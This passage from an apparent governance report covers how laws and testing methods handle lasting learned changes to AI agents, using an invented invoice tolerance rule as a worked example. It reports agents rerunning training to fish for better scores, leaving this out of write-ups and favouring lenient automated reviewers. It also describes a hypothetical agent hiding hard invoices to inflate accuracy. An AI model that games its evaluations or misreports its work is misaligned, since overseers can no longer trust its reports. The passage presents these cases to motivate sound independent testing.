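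The European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject in June 2026. Schnurr recommends that the guidelines cover changes to the model, the surrounding system (including tools and system prompts), safeguards, and human oversight arrangements.

A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes over the original provider's duties. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the original provider must then give the new one technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. A retailer that let a purchased hiring agent learn new selection criteria could therefore become responsible for the whole system.

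### Changes determined in advance

The Act has its own version of a change control plan. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

A provider cannot list every rule that an agent will learn, but it can probably define which kinds of rules the agent may learn and set limits on them. For a hiring agent, the provider might allow new ways of reading dates and job titles on CVs but forbid any learned change to the scoring criteria. The initial assessment would have to show that the system still complies however it changes within those limits.

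Schnurr describes the breadth of the initial assessment as a strategic choice. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but reduces reassessments later. A provider might be tempted to make it so broad that almost any change counts as planned. The check on this is weaker than in the FDA's scheme, where the agency reads a plan before the maker can rely on it. For most Annex III uses, Article 43 lets the provider do the assessment without an outside body. The provider therefore both sets the limits and decides whether the system is safe within them, although regulators can challenge the result.

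Even an honest plan can miss effects on other systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to detect deterioration afterwards. The second system uses the first one's scores to set its alarm thresholds. The vendor of the scoring system recalibrates it under a declared plan, and its accuracy improves for elderly patients. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The same could happen with agents that share a memory store or pass work to one another. A plan for one agent should therefore list the systems that use its output, and the provider should test those too.

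### Human oversight and logs

The AI Act's human oversight and logging duties mostly concern how a system operates, and the 2026 amendments left them unchanged. Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Letting a recruiter reject the agent's shortlist meets much of this requirement. But neither article gives the recruiter a say in whether the agent may keep a new ranking rule.

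Article 17, on quality management, covers the approval process for changes. It requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications and a framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. A provider could set out these responsibilities in an authority table, but the article does not require a particular person to approve each change.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help identify a substantial modification. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is short for a learned change. If a hiring agent adopts a rule in January and a rejected applicant complains in September, the company may already have lawfully deleted January's logs. The technical documentation provides a longer partial record, since the provider must describe relevant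 changes over the system's lifetime and keep the documentation for ten years. To trace a rule to its approver, a company still needs to keep a promotion record for as long as the rule is in use.

### When the EU duties begin

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies should not plan for another delay. Other parts of the Act, including its bans on certain practices and most of its transparency rules, already apply.

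A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date stays outside the new duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards, so a single learned change could bring an old hiring agent under the Act. (Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) The amending regulation does not define a significant change in design, and the phrase differs from "substantial modification", so the two tests may not match. The exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged" according to one sentence of the regulation's preamble, but ends only with a significant change according to another.

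The exemption gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged, even when a change would make them safer. A company that relies on it should keep a full copy of the agent as it was on the start date, including its prompts, rules and memories, and a record of every change since. Otherwise it will struggle to show that the design is still the same.

### Banks and other financial firms

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. The new guidance is SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Many articles and company policies on AI in American banks still refer to SR 11-7.

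According to the new guidance, banks generally validate a model before its first use and keep monitoring it afterwards. If they urgently need to use a model before validating it, they can limit its use or monitor it more closely. They also keep an inventory of models, document them, and make clear who is responsible for each stage. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. Someone approving learned changes to an agent needs the same expertise, independence and influence.

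SR 26-2 expressly excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. It also excludes deterministic rule-based software that rests on no statistical, economic or financial theory. The guidance therefore covers a bank that retrains a conventional credit-scoring model, but not one whose agent rewrites its own instructions. The regulators leave banks to choose suitable controls for excluded systems through their own governance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, announced plans to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

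The guidance is not enforceable even where it applies, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or unsafe or unsound practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Britain relies more on personal responsibility. The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) model risk principles, SS1/23, have applied since May 2024 to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA expects each of these banks to give a named senior manager overall responsibility for its model risk framework. The principles are supervisory expectations, not law, but the senior managers regime behind them is statutory. Regulators must approve people for the most senior roles, and each person approved has a written statement of responsibilities.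 If the bank breaks a rule in an area that a senior manager runs, the regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Treasury consulted in 2025 on simplifying the regime, so firms should check the current procedures for appointments.

The senior manager does not have to sign each change, but might one day have to show that they took reasonable steps, so they have a strong reason to want a clear promotion gate and good records. SS1/23 also goes further than the American guidance by expecting banks to consider applying its controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, even if those methods are not models.

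American broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients and themselves, must similarly name the people who supervise their automated systems. A commentary in the National Law Review proposes extending the idea to autonomous AI generally and requiring documented human approval before a model may modify itself. This is only a proposal, but it comes closer to a legal promotion gate than any other measure in this area.

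### The June order and the September accord

Federal policy on frontier models, the most capable AI models, has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a threshold based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Officials had 60 days to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to these models. The access lasts for up to 30 days before a model's planned release to other trusted partners, so it can begin well before the public release.

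Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Leading developers agreed to the framework in August, but the government did not publish it, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent the president a coalition letter asking for the framework's release. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether developers are supposed to submit updates to models the government has already seen.

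The order does not settle the matter, and a 30-day review would be a poor fit for frequent retraining. A developer that updated a covered model every five hours, as often as Cursor updates Composer, would produce 144 versions during one review. Changes to an agent's memories, prompts or skills are even further from what the order describes, though a new skill could make an agent more capable in a cyberattack.

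The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, deals with developers' internal controls. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers:

1. Controls inside the company monitor models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended access to other systems.
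2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), described the approach as "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord sets no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two audits may not be comparable.

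The administration and the companies have since agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee review compliance by then. These deadlines are for setting up the controls, so meeting them will not show whether the controls work.

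Since the accord covers deployment as well as training, an auditor could examine how a company approves updates to a released model. But the auditor checks the company's controls as a whole and does not approve individual changes. If a company has no approval step for small updates, the four layers don't clearly require it to add one.

The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific about roles. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can sign it to help them meet their duties under the AI Act, which apply whether or not they sign. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also describe the allocation in their safety frameworks.

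### Comparing the rules and placing the invoice rule

| Rule | Legal force | Named approver | Prior approval | Retained logs or records | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Statute, with nonbinding guidance | No particular person; the maker's quality system must approve design changes | The FDA authorises the plan, not each change under it | Quality-system records | The FDA reviews the plan |
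| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | None for changes; named people oversee use | New assessment after a substantial modification, often by the provider itself | Logs for at least six months; technical documentation for ten years | Only for some systems |
| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | Not enforceable; excludes agentic AI | Clear roles recommended | Validation generally comes before first use | Inventory and documentation, with no fixed period | Optional; independent experts may be internal |
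| UK principles and senior managers regime | Supervisory expectations backed by a statutory regime | A senior manager answers for the framework, not each change | The regulator approves the manager | Inventory and documentation | Validation must be independent but may be internal |
| June 2026 order | Voluntary for developers | None | None; government access for up to 30 days | None specified | Government tests of cyber capabilities |
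| White House Accord | Voluntary | None | None | None specified | External auditor |

None of these rules requires a named person to approve every lasting change to an agent. The rules for device makers come closest, because they require makers to approve each design change through their quality systems. A company that wants a named approver for each change will usually have to set that requirement itself.

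Almost none of these laws and rules cover the invented 2% rule. It does not involve medical devices, and the AI Act does not list paying vendors as a high-risk use. The American bank guidance would not cover it even at a large bank, because the rule is simple and deterministic and an agent applies it. A British bank might have to consider whether the rule was complex and important enough for SS1/23, but a one-line rule probably is not complex. The order and the accord concern the developer of the underlying model, not the customer that uses it to pay invoices.

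The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the law most likely to matter. If the company is listed on an American stock exchange, the Act requires its managers to assess its internal controls over financial reporting every year. At larger listed companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on them. Comparing an invoice with its purchase order is a typical control, and the 2% rule would loosen it by as much as $4.8 million a year. Whether that sum is material depends on the company's size. The Act prescribes no approval procedure for agents, but an auditor might well ask who approved the tolerance, when, and on what evidence, so the company should be able to answer.

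A different learned rule could bring the same agent under the AI Act. Suppose the agent notices that some clerks make fewer mistakes and proposes sending them the most difficult invoices. Annex III includes systems intended to allocate work based on individual behaviour or to evaluate employees' performance, so a company in the EU that adopts this seemingly harmless rule might turn an ordinary invoice agent into a high-risk system and become its provider. Schnurr considers the Act poorly suited to cases where an agent's purpose emerges from its own behaviour rather than from a deliberate decision. But if a person approves the rule, the company will find it hard to argue that the new use was unintended. Whoever assigns the risk tiers should therefore compare each proposal with Annex III and send any possible match to a lawyer before the approver decides.

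## Testing a proposed change before review

A proposal to change an agent comes with a claim that the change will help. The evidence package lets an approver check that claim without relying on the proposer's word. It has eight parts:

| Part | How to produce it |
|---|---|
| The failure that prompted the change | Save the inputs, tool results and output of each case, with the correct answer |
| Replay on that failure | Rerun those cases with and without the change |
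| Protected cases | Do the same with cases the agent already handles well |
| Held-out set | Run both versions on cases that nobody used to write or tune the change |
| Changes in authority or scope | Compare tools, data, limits and affected users before and after |
| Sources of the evidence | Record who or what supplied each case and correction |
| Known counterexamples | Search for cases where the change gives the wrong result, and list earlier drafts that failed |
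| Rollback plan | Rehearse restoring the previous version, and explain how to repair any harm |

A tier 1 change may need only the replays and an automatic check of permissions, while a tier 3 change needs all eight.

A proposed change has to stay fixed while the tests run. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends freezing the change before drawing its final test cases. If someone rewords a rule after the tests, the results apply only to the old wording.

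### Reproducing the failure

One failure is a weak reason for a lasting change. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a self-improving system for data analysis, points out that a single failure may come from an ambiguous request or from chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. It recommends waiting for more evidence from related cases.

During a replay, the tools have to return recorded or simulated responses, because otherwise replaying a payment could pay the vendor twice. The agent should run several times with the change and several times without it, since the unchanged agent might succeed on a second attempt.

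A procedure taken from a successful attempt can still fail this kind of test. *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) tested learned updates to OpenETA, an agent that controls a simulated robot arm, and no candidate passed all four tests. An update had to obey fixed tool and safety rules, pass a review kept separate from the process that wrote it, reproduce success on the original task, and then improve results on held-out tasks without causing new violations.

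One candidate was a playbook extracted from a successful run. The agent loaded it only when it faced exactly the same task. In 30 trials with new random seeds, the agent succeeded once with the playbook and four times without it. Even if the difference is due to chance, it gives no reason to promote the playbook. The agent also took more turns and ran out of time more often with the playbook.

### The Self-Healing Harness study

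*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* gives unusually detailed figures on what replay catches. Its evaluator scores the agent's work from 0 to 1 on measures such as task completion and correct tool calls. If the scores stall or drop and a closer check finds a specific error, the harness saves the session as a case. The agent then reads a notice about the failure and writes a rule to prevent it, but the agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the saved cases or the promotion record.

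The harness replays up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected cases. It promotes the rule if both of these conditions hold:

- The score that the rule is meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 on at least one failure case.
- No score on any replayed case falls by 0.05 or more.

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file and proposes a rule to verify the path before any destructive action. A gain of 0.30 on that failure would be enough to promote the rule, but a loss of 0.05 on any measure in a protected case would block it, however large the gain.

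When replay is impossible or inconclusive, the harness runs a forward trial. It puts the rule in force for three new sessions and promotes it if the failure stops or becomes at least five percentage points less frequent. This test is much weaker than replay. It uses no protected cases, so it cannot detect harm to other work. If there is no earlier history, the harness also uses a prior failure rate of 100 percent, so a rule passes if even one of the three sessions is free of the failure. Replay was not possible on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and the harness promoted all 70 rules that agents proposed there.

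The study compared agents with and without the harness in 16 paired runs, across four models and four task sets: Terminal-Bench, everyday app tasks in AppWorld, and airline and retail customer service in τ²-bench. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the harness promoted 1,244 and rejected 1,062.

Replay accounted for 383 of the rejections. In 172 of these, the rule did not improve performance on the failure that prompted it. In the other 211 (55%), the rule improved performance on that failure but harmed a protected case, in one instance cutting a task-completion score by 0.60. If the gate had tested each rule only on its original failure, all 211 would have passed.

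The harness must have missed some harmful rules, because it checked at most two protected cases each time and did not choose them for their relevance to the rule. The count of harmful rules could also be too high, because the harness compared each replay with the score from the original session instead of a fresh run without the rule. Failure cases were collected because they scored badly, and protected cases because they scored well. On a rerun, chance alone will tend to raise the low scores and lower the high ones, which looks the same as a rule fixing one case and breaking another. Some of the 211 rejections are therefore probably noise, and the study did not repeat replays to measure how many.

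The paper also doesn't make clear how many rules got the stronger test. Replay accounts for 803 decisions, including 420 promotions. The paper attributes the rest, which would be 1,503, to forward trials, but it counts only 439 forward-trial events outside Terminal-Bench.

Agents with the harness had higher average task-completion scores in all 16 comparisons, but the gains were mostly small. In one of the largest comparisons, which used 166 AppWorld tasks and the model GPT-5.6 Terra, the average rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Only two gains had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

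The study also does not show that the gate produced the gains, because it never ran the same agents with every rule admitted immediately. The rules might have helped just as much without the gate. The rejected rules might have been harmless in live work, or the harness's later checks might have caught the damage. Old logs are not enough to settle this, since an agent that kept a bad rule would meet different failures and write different rules. All the runs also used one random seed, and the harness learned from the same stream of tasks used to measure its performance.

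### Rules that pass separately and do harm together

In the AppWorld run with GPT-5.6 Luna, the average number of active rules, all of which had passed the gate, grew from 13 in the first quarter of the tasks to 70 in the last. The harness's advantage over the unmodified agent fell each quarter, from +0.017 to +0.009, +0.006 and finally −0.016. Meanwhile, the text the model had to read on each turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times the unmodified agent's.

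The extra text may have distracted the model, or the rules may have given it conflicting advice. The data fit either explanation. The number of rules alone cannot fully explain the result, since the run with GPT-5.6 Terra kept its advantage throughout as its rule set grew from 10 to 47. Only five of the 16 runs had quarter-by-quarter data, and three of those improved over time while two declined.

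To guard against this problem, the harness replays all the saved cases with every active rule and fails the set if any score drops by 0.05. This check could not have detected the decline, because it replays only cases saved after a failure, whereas the decline was spread across all the tasks and averaged well below 0.05. Replaying an old session also may not reproduce how the agent searches through 70 rules in live work.

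An evidence package should state how many rules are already active, and the tester should run the candidate alongside all of them. The team should also occasionally compare how the agent performs on a sample of ordinary tasks with all its learned rules and with none. If the rules no longer help as a set, the approver can insist on retiring some before adding another.

### What the testing cost

Running the tasks cost $177.06 without the harness and $211.46 with it. Repairs added $92.90, bringing the total to $304.36, or 1.72 times the cost without the harness. Delay was a bigger problem than cost, because the agent had to wait for an evaluation after every turn. The average AppWorld attempt with GPT-5.6 Terra went from 17 seconds to 109. A company that tests proposals overnight would avoid most of this delay in its live tasks.

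The evaluator needed testing as well. During development, 14% of its sampled explanations wrongly faulted the agent for using the harness's own read-only tools, and 31 scores were unjustified zeros. Clearer instructions reduced the first error to 0.17% of sampled explanations and the second to one score. Before using an evaluator on a proposal, a tester can check for such faults by giving it cases with known answers. The package should also record which version of the evaluator produced the scores.

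### Choosing protected and held-out cases

Two protected cases chosen without regard to the rule will miss most of its side effects. If a rule has explicit conditions, software can search past work for every case that meets them or narrowly fails to. Agent Gym's coded check for unintended matches does part of this. For a prompt change, which affects every session, the protected set should cover each main type of task. People should also add any case where a mistake would be serious, even if the case is rare.

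Held-out cases address a different weakness, which is that an agent can write a rule that fits the failures it has seen and little else. To prevent this, Lonkar divides test data into development, validation and audit cases. The agent can use the development cases freely, the team can compare drafts on the validation cases, and the audit cases stay hidden until the candidate is frozen. If a poor audit result leads to a new draft, that draft needs new audit cases, because the old ones have influenced it. Lonkar also recommends logging who has seen which audit results. Lonkar has not tested this theoretical scheme on a working agent.

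The held-out cases also need to differ from the development cases, because the agent's future work will too. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learn from simulated market trading, freezing each agent's memories or skills at several points and trying them on unseen episodes. All five methods that evolve skills beat a non-learning agent on episodes similar to the training ones. When the format of the market information or the set of opponents changed, three of the five did worse than the non-learning agent. One method, SkillOpt, went from a gain of 0.763 to a loss of 0.273.

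Lin and colleagues switched off the learned material during some tests to check whether it caused the gains. They found that agents often generated candidates with large held-out gains, but the selected updates had smaller gains. Better testing might therefore improve these agents more than better candidates would.

### Why the agent's own account is not evidence

Agents can mislead a reviewer without stating anything false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to try to invent a new training method. Both struggled and reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce better scores. Transcripts show they recognised that this would falsely inflate their results.

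Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both agents described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's achieved, on a generous assessment, 35% of the gain from a method designed by human researchers. Adjusting for the slower training it caused and excluding the reruns reduced that figure to 15%. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

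An approver would have learned little about the reruns from Fable 5's write-ups and nothing from Sol's. An agent testing a learned rule could likewise replay a failure 20 times and report only the one success. Software outside the agent's control should therefore run the tests. The team should decide beforehand how many runs to do and keep every result, including those from runs that crashed. The agent's explanation is still useful because it suggests what to test.

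Agents should not choose their own evaluators. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes agents that sent their two research papers to several automated reviewers, gave too much weight to the most lenient one, and cited it in their final reports. Human experts rejected both papers.

Even independent tests can mislead if nobody checks how the agent passed them. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, tried to estimate the length of task that Sol can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. An invoice agent could cheat less visibly, for example by marking difficult invoices "awaiting vendor" so that they are left out of the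 accuracy score. The tester should read a sample of the successful cases as well as the failures.

### Where the evidence came from

Ten examples from one person are weaker evidence than they seem, because that person may be mistaken, have unusual preferences or want the agent to learn something harmful. The package should list the source of each case and correction, and group together any that are not independent. For example, if an agent summarises one clerk's complaint in three memories, they should count as one complaint.

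Chen and colleagues report a small test of an automatic check that blocks a candidate skill if all its support comes from a single cluster of related records. The check blocked all 25 bad candidates, which would otherwise have become skills.

The result is encouraging but narrow. The test took as given which records belonged together, which is often the hardest thing to work out in practice. It included few harmless candidates, so it gives little evidence of how often the check would block a good change. People acting together could also make their records look independent. Some correct rules will have only one source, such as a tax specialist who is the only employee to notice a mistake. A lack of variety should prompt a closer look, but it should not lead to automatic rejection of a rule like the specialist's.

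The authority behind each source matters too. An employee's instruction and a sentence from a vendor's email may use the same words, but only the employee can set company policy. Chen and colleagues' AuthMem-Bench experiment compared ways of keeping this distinction in an agent's memory. Describing the source in ordinary language reduced prohibited actions but did not eliminate them. In one selected set-up, structured authority labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero across 350 pairs of cases, with almost no effect on authorised tasks. A package should likewise record authority in a fixed field that software can check.

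### Authority, counterexamples and rollback

Software can list an agent's tools, data stores, network access and spending limits before and after a change and flag any difference. Lonkar treats these checks as pass or fail, so a higher task score cannot make up for a forbidden permission.

A change can also make an agent less cautious without changing its permissions. A line such as "avoid unnecessary questions" could stop the agent from asking before it pays. To catch this, Chen and colleagues propose testing the agent on a fixed set of situations with and without the change. The tester checks whether the agent still asks for confirmation, refuses what it should refuse and prefers newer evidence to older. If any of this gets worse, the team should narrow the change, quarantine it or send it for review, even if task scores don't drop.

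Proposers have little reason to look for counterexamples, so the tester should. Useful ones include past refusals, corrections, failures and near misses. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring what share of these cases the selection process keeps or consults. They also distinguish cases that the process saw and discarded from cases that could never have arisen. For example, if an agent has no way to refuse an invoice, its history will contain no correct refusals, which does not show that refusing is unnecessary. The package should include rejected drafts for a similar reason. If twelve versions of a rule failed and the thirteenth passed, it may simply have been lucky. (How much stricter the test should become after repeated attempts is a statistical question.)

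The rollback plan names the version to restore, the people who can restore it and how long that takes. The tester should try the plan in a copy of the system, since an untested plan may not work. To repair any harm, the team also needs to find every action the agent took under the change, which usually means attaching the change's identifier to each action.

### Testing the 2% rule

The invented 2% rule applies when the vendor is approved and the invoice total is within 2% of the purchase order. Both conditions are exact, so software can apply the rule to all 10,000 of last month's invoices. Suppose 4,000 meet both conditions. Of these, the agent had accepted 3,360 and rejected 640. Clerks later paid 600 of the rejected invoices and refused the other 40.

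With the rule in force, the agent would have accepted all 640. Its errors would have fallen by 28%, from 2,000 to 2,000 − 600 + 40 = 1,440. But it would also have paid 40 invoices that the company had good reason to stop, and the Self-Healing Harness would reject a rule that harmed even one protected case.

The tester should replay these groups of invoices, inventing examples where the records contain none:

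| Cases | Example | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Failures behind the rule | $5,012 billed on a $5,000 order because of rounding | Accept |
| Disputed prices | $10,150 billed on a $10,000 order after a price rise that nobody agreed to | Send to a clerk |
| Duplicates | A second invoice for an order already paid | Send to a clerk |
| Changed bank details | The right total with a new account number | Send to a clerk |
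| Short deliveries | The full price for 98 of 100 units | Send to a clerk |
| Totals just over the limit | $10,201 billed on a $10,000 order | Send to a clerk |
| Lapsed vendors | A vendor removed from the approved list last week | Send to a clerk |
| Held-out invoices | A later month, including vendors absent from the development cases | No new wrong payments |

The rule fails as drafted because it checks only the vendor's status and the total. It would accept the disputed price, the duplicate, the changed account and the short delivery, any one of which should be enough to reject the rule. A better draft would waive only the check for an exact price match, keep every other check and cap the difference at $25. It would still accept the rounding error. Because these results prompted the new draft, it needs to be tested on a fresh held-out set.

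Even the better draft could be wrong if the agent learned it from mistaken approvals. If one clerk approved 540 of the 600 paid invoices, the agent may have learned that clerk's habit of approving invoices despite small differences. Someone from purchasing should check a sample of the 600 against the vendors' contracts. If many of the payments were mistakes, the agent was right to reject those invoices, and there is little reason to adopt the rule.

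Replay also cannot show how vendors will react, because last month's vendors did not know about the tolerance. Once they notice it, some may start adding $24 to every bill. The approver should therefore see the maximum loss under the cap, $100,000 a month, next to the fall in the error rate.

Finally, the tester should switch the rule off in a copy of the payment system and confirm that a $5,012 invoice goes back to a clerk. The system should then be able to list every payment the rule allowed, with the vendor and the amount paid above the order, so the company can try to recover the money.

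## Setting the pass mark when changes keep coming

Even a test that passes only 5% of useless changes will let some through if an agent proposes enough of them. If it proposes 20 useless changes, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 useless proposals a month, the company should expect to promote about five of them, even if it runs every test correctly and nobody cheats.

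Many self-improving agents use a much looser rule and keep any change that raises the score on a small test set. A useless change can pass that test almost half the time, because two equally good versions rarely get the same score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the rule on small language models that answered school maths questions while another model proposed edits to their prompt. The rule used the same 40 questions in every round, and the paper checked each accepted edit on 120 others. When the models' answers varied from run to run and there was no large improvement to find, the rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72% and 100% of these brought no improvement on the other questions, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

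ZayxShawn's alternative works like a series of bets. The tester runs the current agent and the candidate on the same questions and ignores any that both get right or both get wrong. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets half the current total on the candidate for each remaining question. The total is multiplied by 1.5 if only the candidate is right, and by 0.5 if only the current agent is right. The change passes if the total reaches $20. A useless change has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that total, however often the tester checks it. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, but a candidate with one loss needs ten wins.

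In the same trials, this test accepted fewer than one edit per run. When ZayxShawn planted one large improvement among the proposals, the test found it every time and accepted nothing else. It did less well with a smaller one, capturing 0.14 of a possible 0.18. The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so 20 useless candidates could still have a 64% chance of producing at least one bad promotion.

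### How much improvement is enough

A change can also pass because it really does fix some failures, while it damages work that the agent used to do well. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive a condition under which the improvement must outweigh the damage. They score each task from 0 to 1 and consider a change worth adopting if it raises the average score over all the tasks that users bring. The condition uses three quantities:

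- Z is the share of tasks that the current agent fails.
- L is the amount that the change adds to the overall average through those failed tasks. It equals Z times the average improvement on them.
- δ is a limit on how much the scores of currently successful tasks may change on average, counting rises and falls alike.

The overall gain is the sum of the effects on the two groups:

gain = L + (1 − Z) × (average change on successful tasks)

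In the worst case, every change on the successful tasks is a loss, so their average falls by δ. This gives the adoption condition:

gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

The invoice agent gets 2,000 of 10,000 invoices wrong each month, so Z = 0.20. Suppose the company sets δ at 0.02. The change could then spoil up to 2% of the 8,000 invoices that the agent now gets right, which is 160 invoices, or 0.016 of the total. The condition guarantees an improvement if L is more than 0.016, so the change must fix more than 160 errors. If L = 0.03, the change fixes 300 errors, and the gain is at least 0.03 − 0.016 = 0.014, or 140 fewer errors a month. L is the share of all invoices that the change fixes, not the share of failures. Here the change fixes 300 of the 2,000 failures, or 15%, so L = 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03.

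The first draft of the invented 2% rule meets this condition easily. It fixed 600 errors, so L = 0.06, and it made 40 of the 8,000 correct decisions wrong, a share of 0.005. The gain is 0.06 − 0.80 × 0.005 = 0.056. This calculation gives a wrong payment the same weight as a needless query to a clerk. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantees concern averages. The company could give wrong payments more weight in the score, and it should keep its protected cases as a separate test.

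### Sampling error and the cost of proving small gains

The company can only estimate these quantities from a sample of invoices. Cai and colleagues therefore add a margin of error to each one and assume that every error goes against the change. The measured L must reach a threshold τ, the measured change on successful tasks must not exceed δ, and the threshold must satisfy:

τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0

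Ẑ is the measured failure rate, and ε_L, ε_Z and ε_D are the margins for L, the failure rate and the change on successful tasks. Suppose τ = 0.03 and the test is large enough to give margins of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.005. The left side is then 0.025 − 0.81 × 0.025, or about 0.005. The change passes, but the guaranteed gain has fallen from 0.014 to 0.005. If a smaller test makes all three margins 0.01, the left side is 0.02 − 0.81 × 0.03, or about −0.004, and the same change fails. Halving a margin usually takes about four times as many test cases.

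Small tests can therefore reject many good changes. Cai and colleagues generated 288 candidate changes to an agent that solves data-science problems. Later tests with repeated runs suggested that between 26% and 39% of the candidates met the target for improvement, depending on how the agent generated them. The gate tested each candidate on only 48 tasks and accepted two. It rejected one candidate with an estimated L of 0.146, well above the required 0.05, because the margin of error put the lower limit at 0.038. Further runs showed that this candidate's L was at least 0.055 on the tasks they used.

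Proving a gain becomes harder as the agent improves. Suppose the invoice agent now gets 98% of invoices right and δ is still 0.02. The possible damage is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, while fixing every remaining error would add only 0.02. Almost any sampling error makes the condition impossible to meet, even for a change that does no harm.

The company can get past this ceiling by measuring how much each candidate loses on successful tasks, instead of assuming it loses the full allowance. But proving the remaining gains still takes many trial runs. Cai and colleagues show that the number needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the gap between the agent's average score and a perfect one. In the test they designed, the number of tasks and the number of runs per task each grow roughly as 1/u², so halving the gap multiplies both by about four. At some point it makes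 sense to stop looking for small average gains and consider only changes that prevent serious errors.

### What Regimes promoted

Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, describes an automatic improvement loop for an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. Each proposed change goes through four gates in this order:

1. Static checks reject code with a forbidden import or an invalid structure.
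2. A sandbox run rejects code that crashes.
3. On the 50 questions used to diagnose the agent's failures, the change must reduce the targeted kind of failure without lowering overall accuracy.
4. On 100 held-out questions, accuracy must not fall by more than a set threshold allows.

In an early run, accuracy rose by 0.18 on the diagnostic questions, which were used to develop the changes, but by only 0.04 on the held-out questions. Nakajima then ran the loop on five new divisions of the questions, and held-out accuracy rose by 0.08, 0.06, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.01. Two of these gains were statistically significant when tested individually, but only one remained so after correcting for the five tests. All five divisions drew on the same 500 questions, so they are not fully independent.

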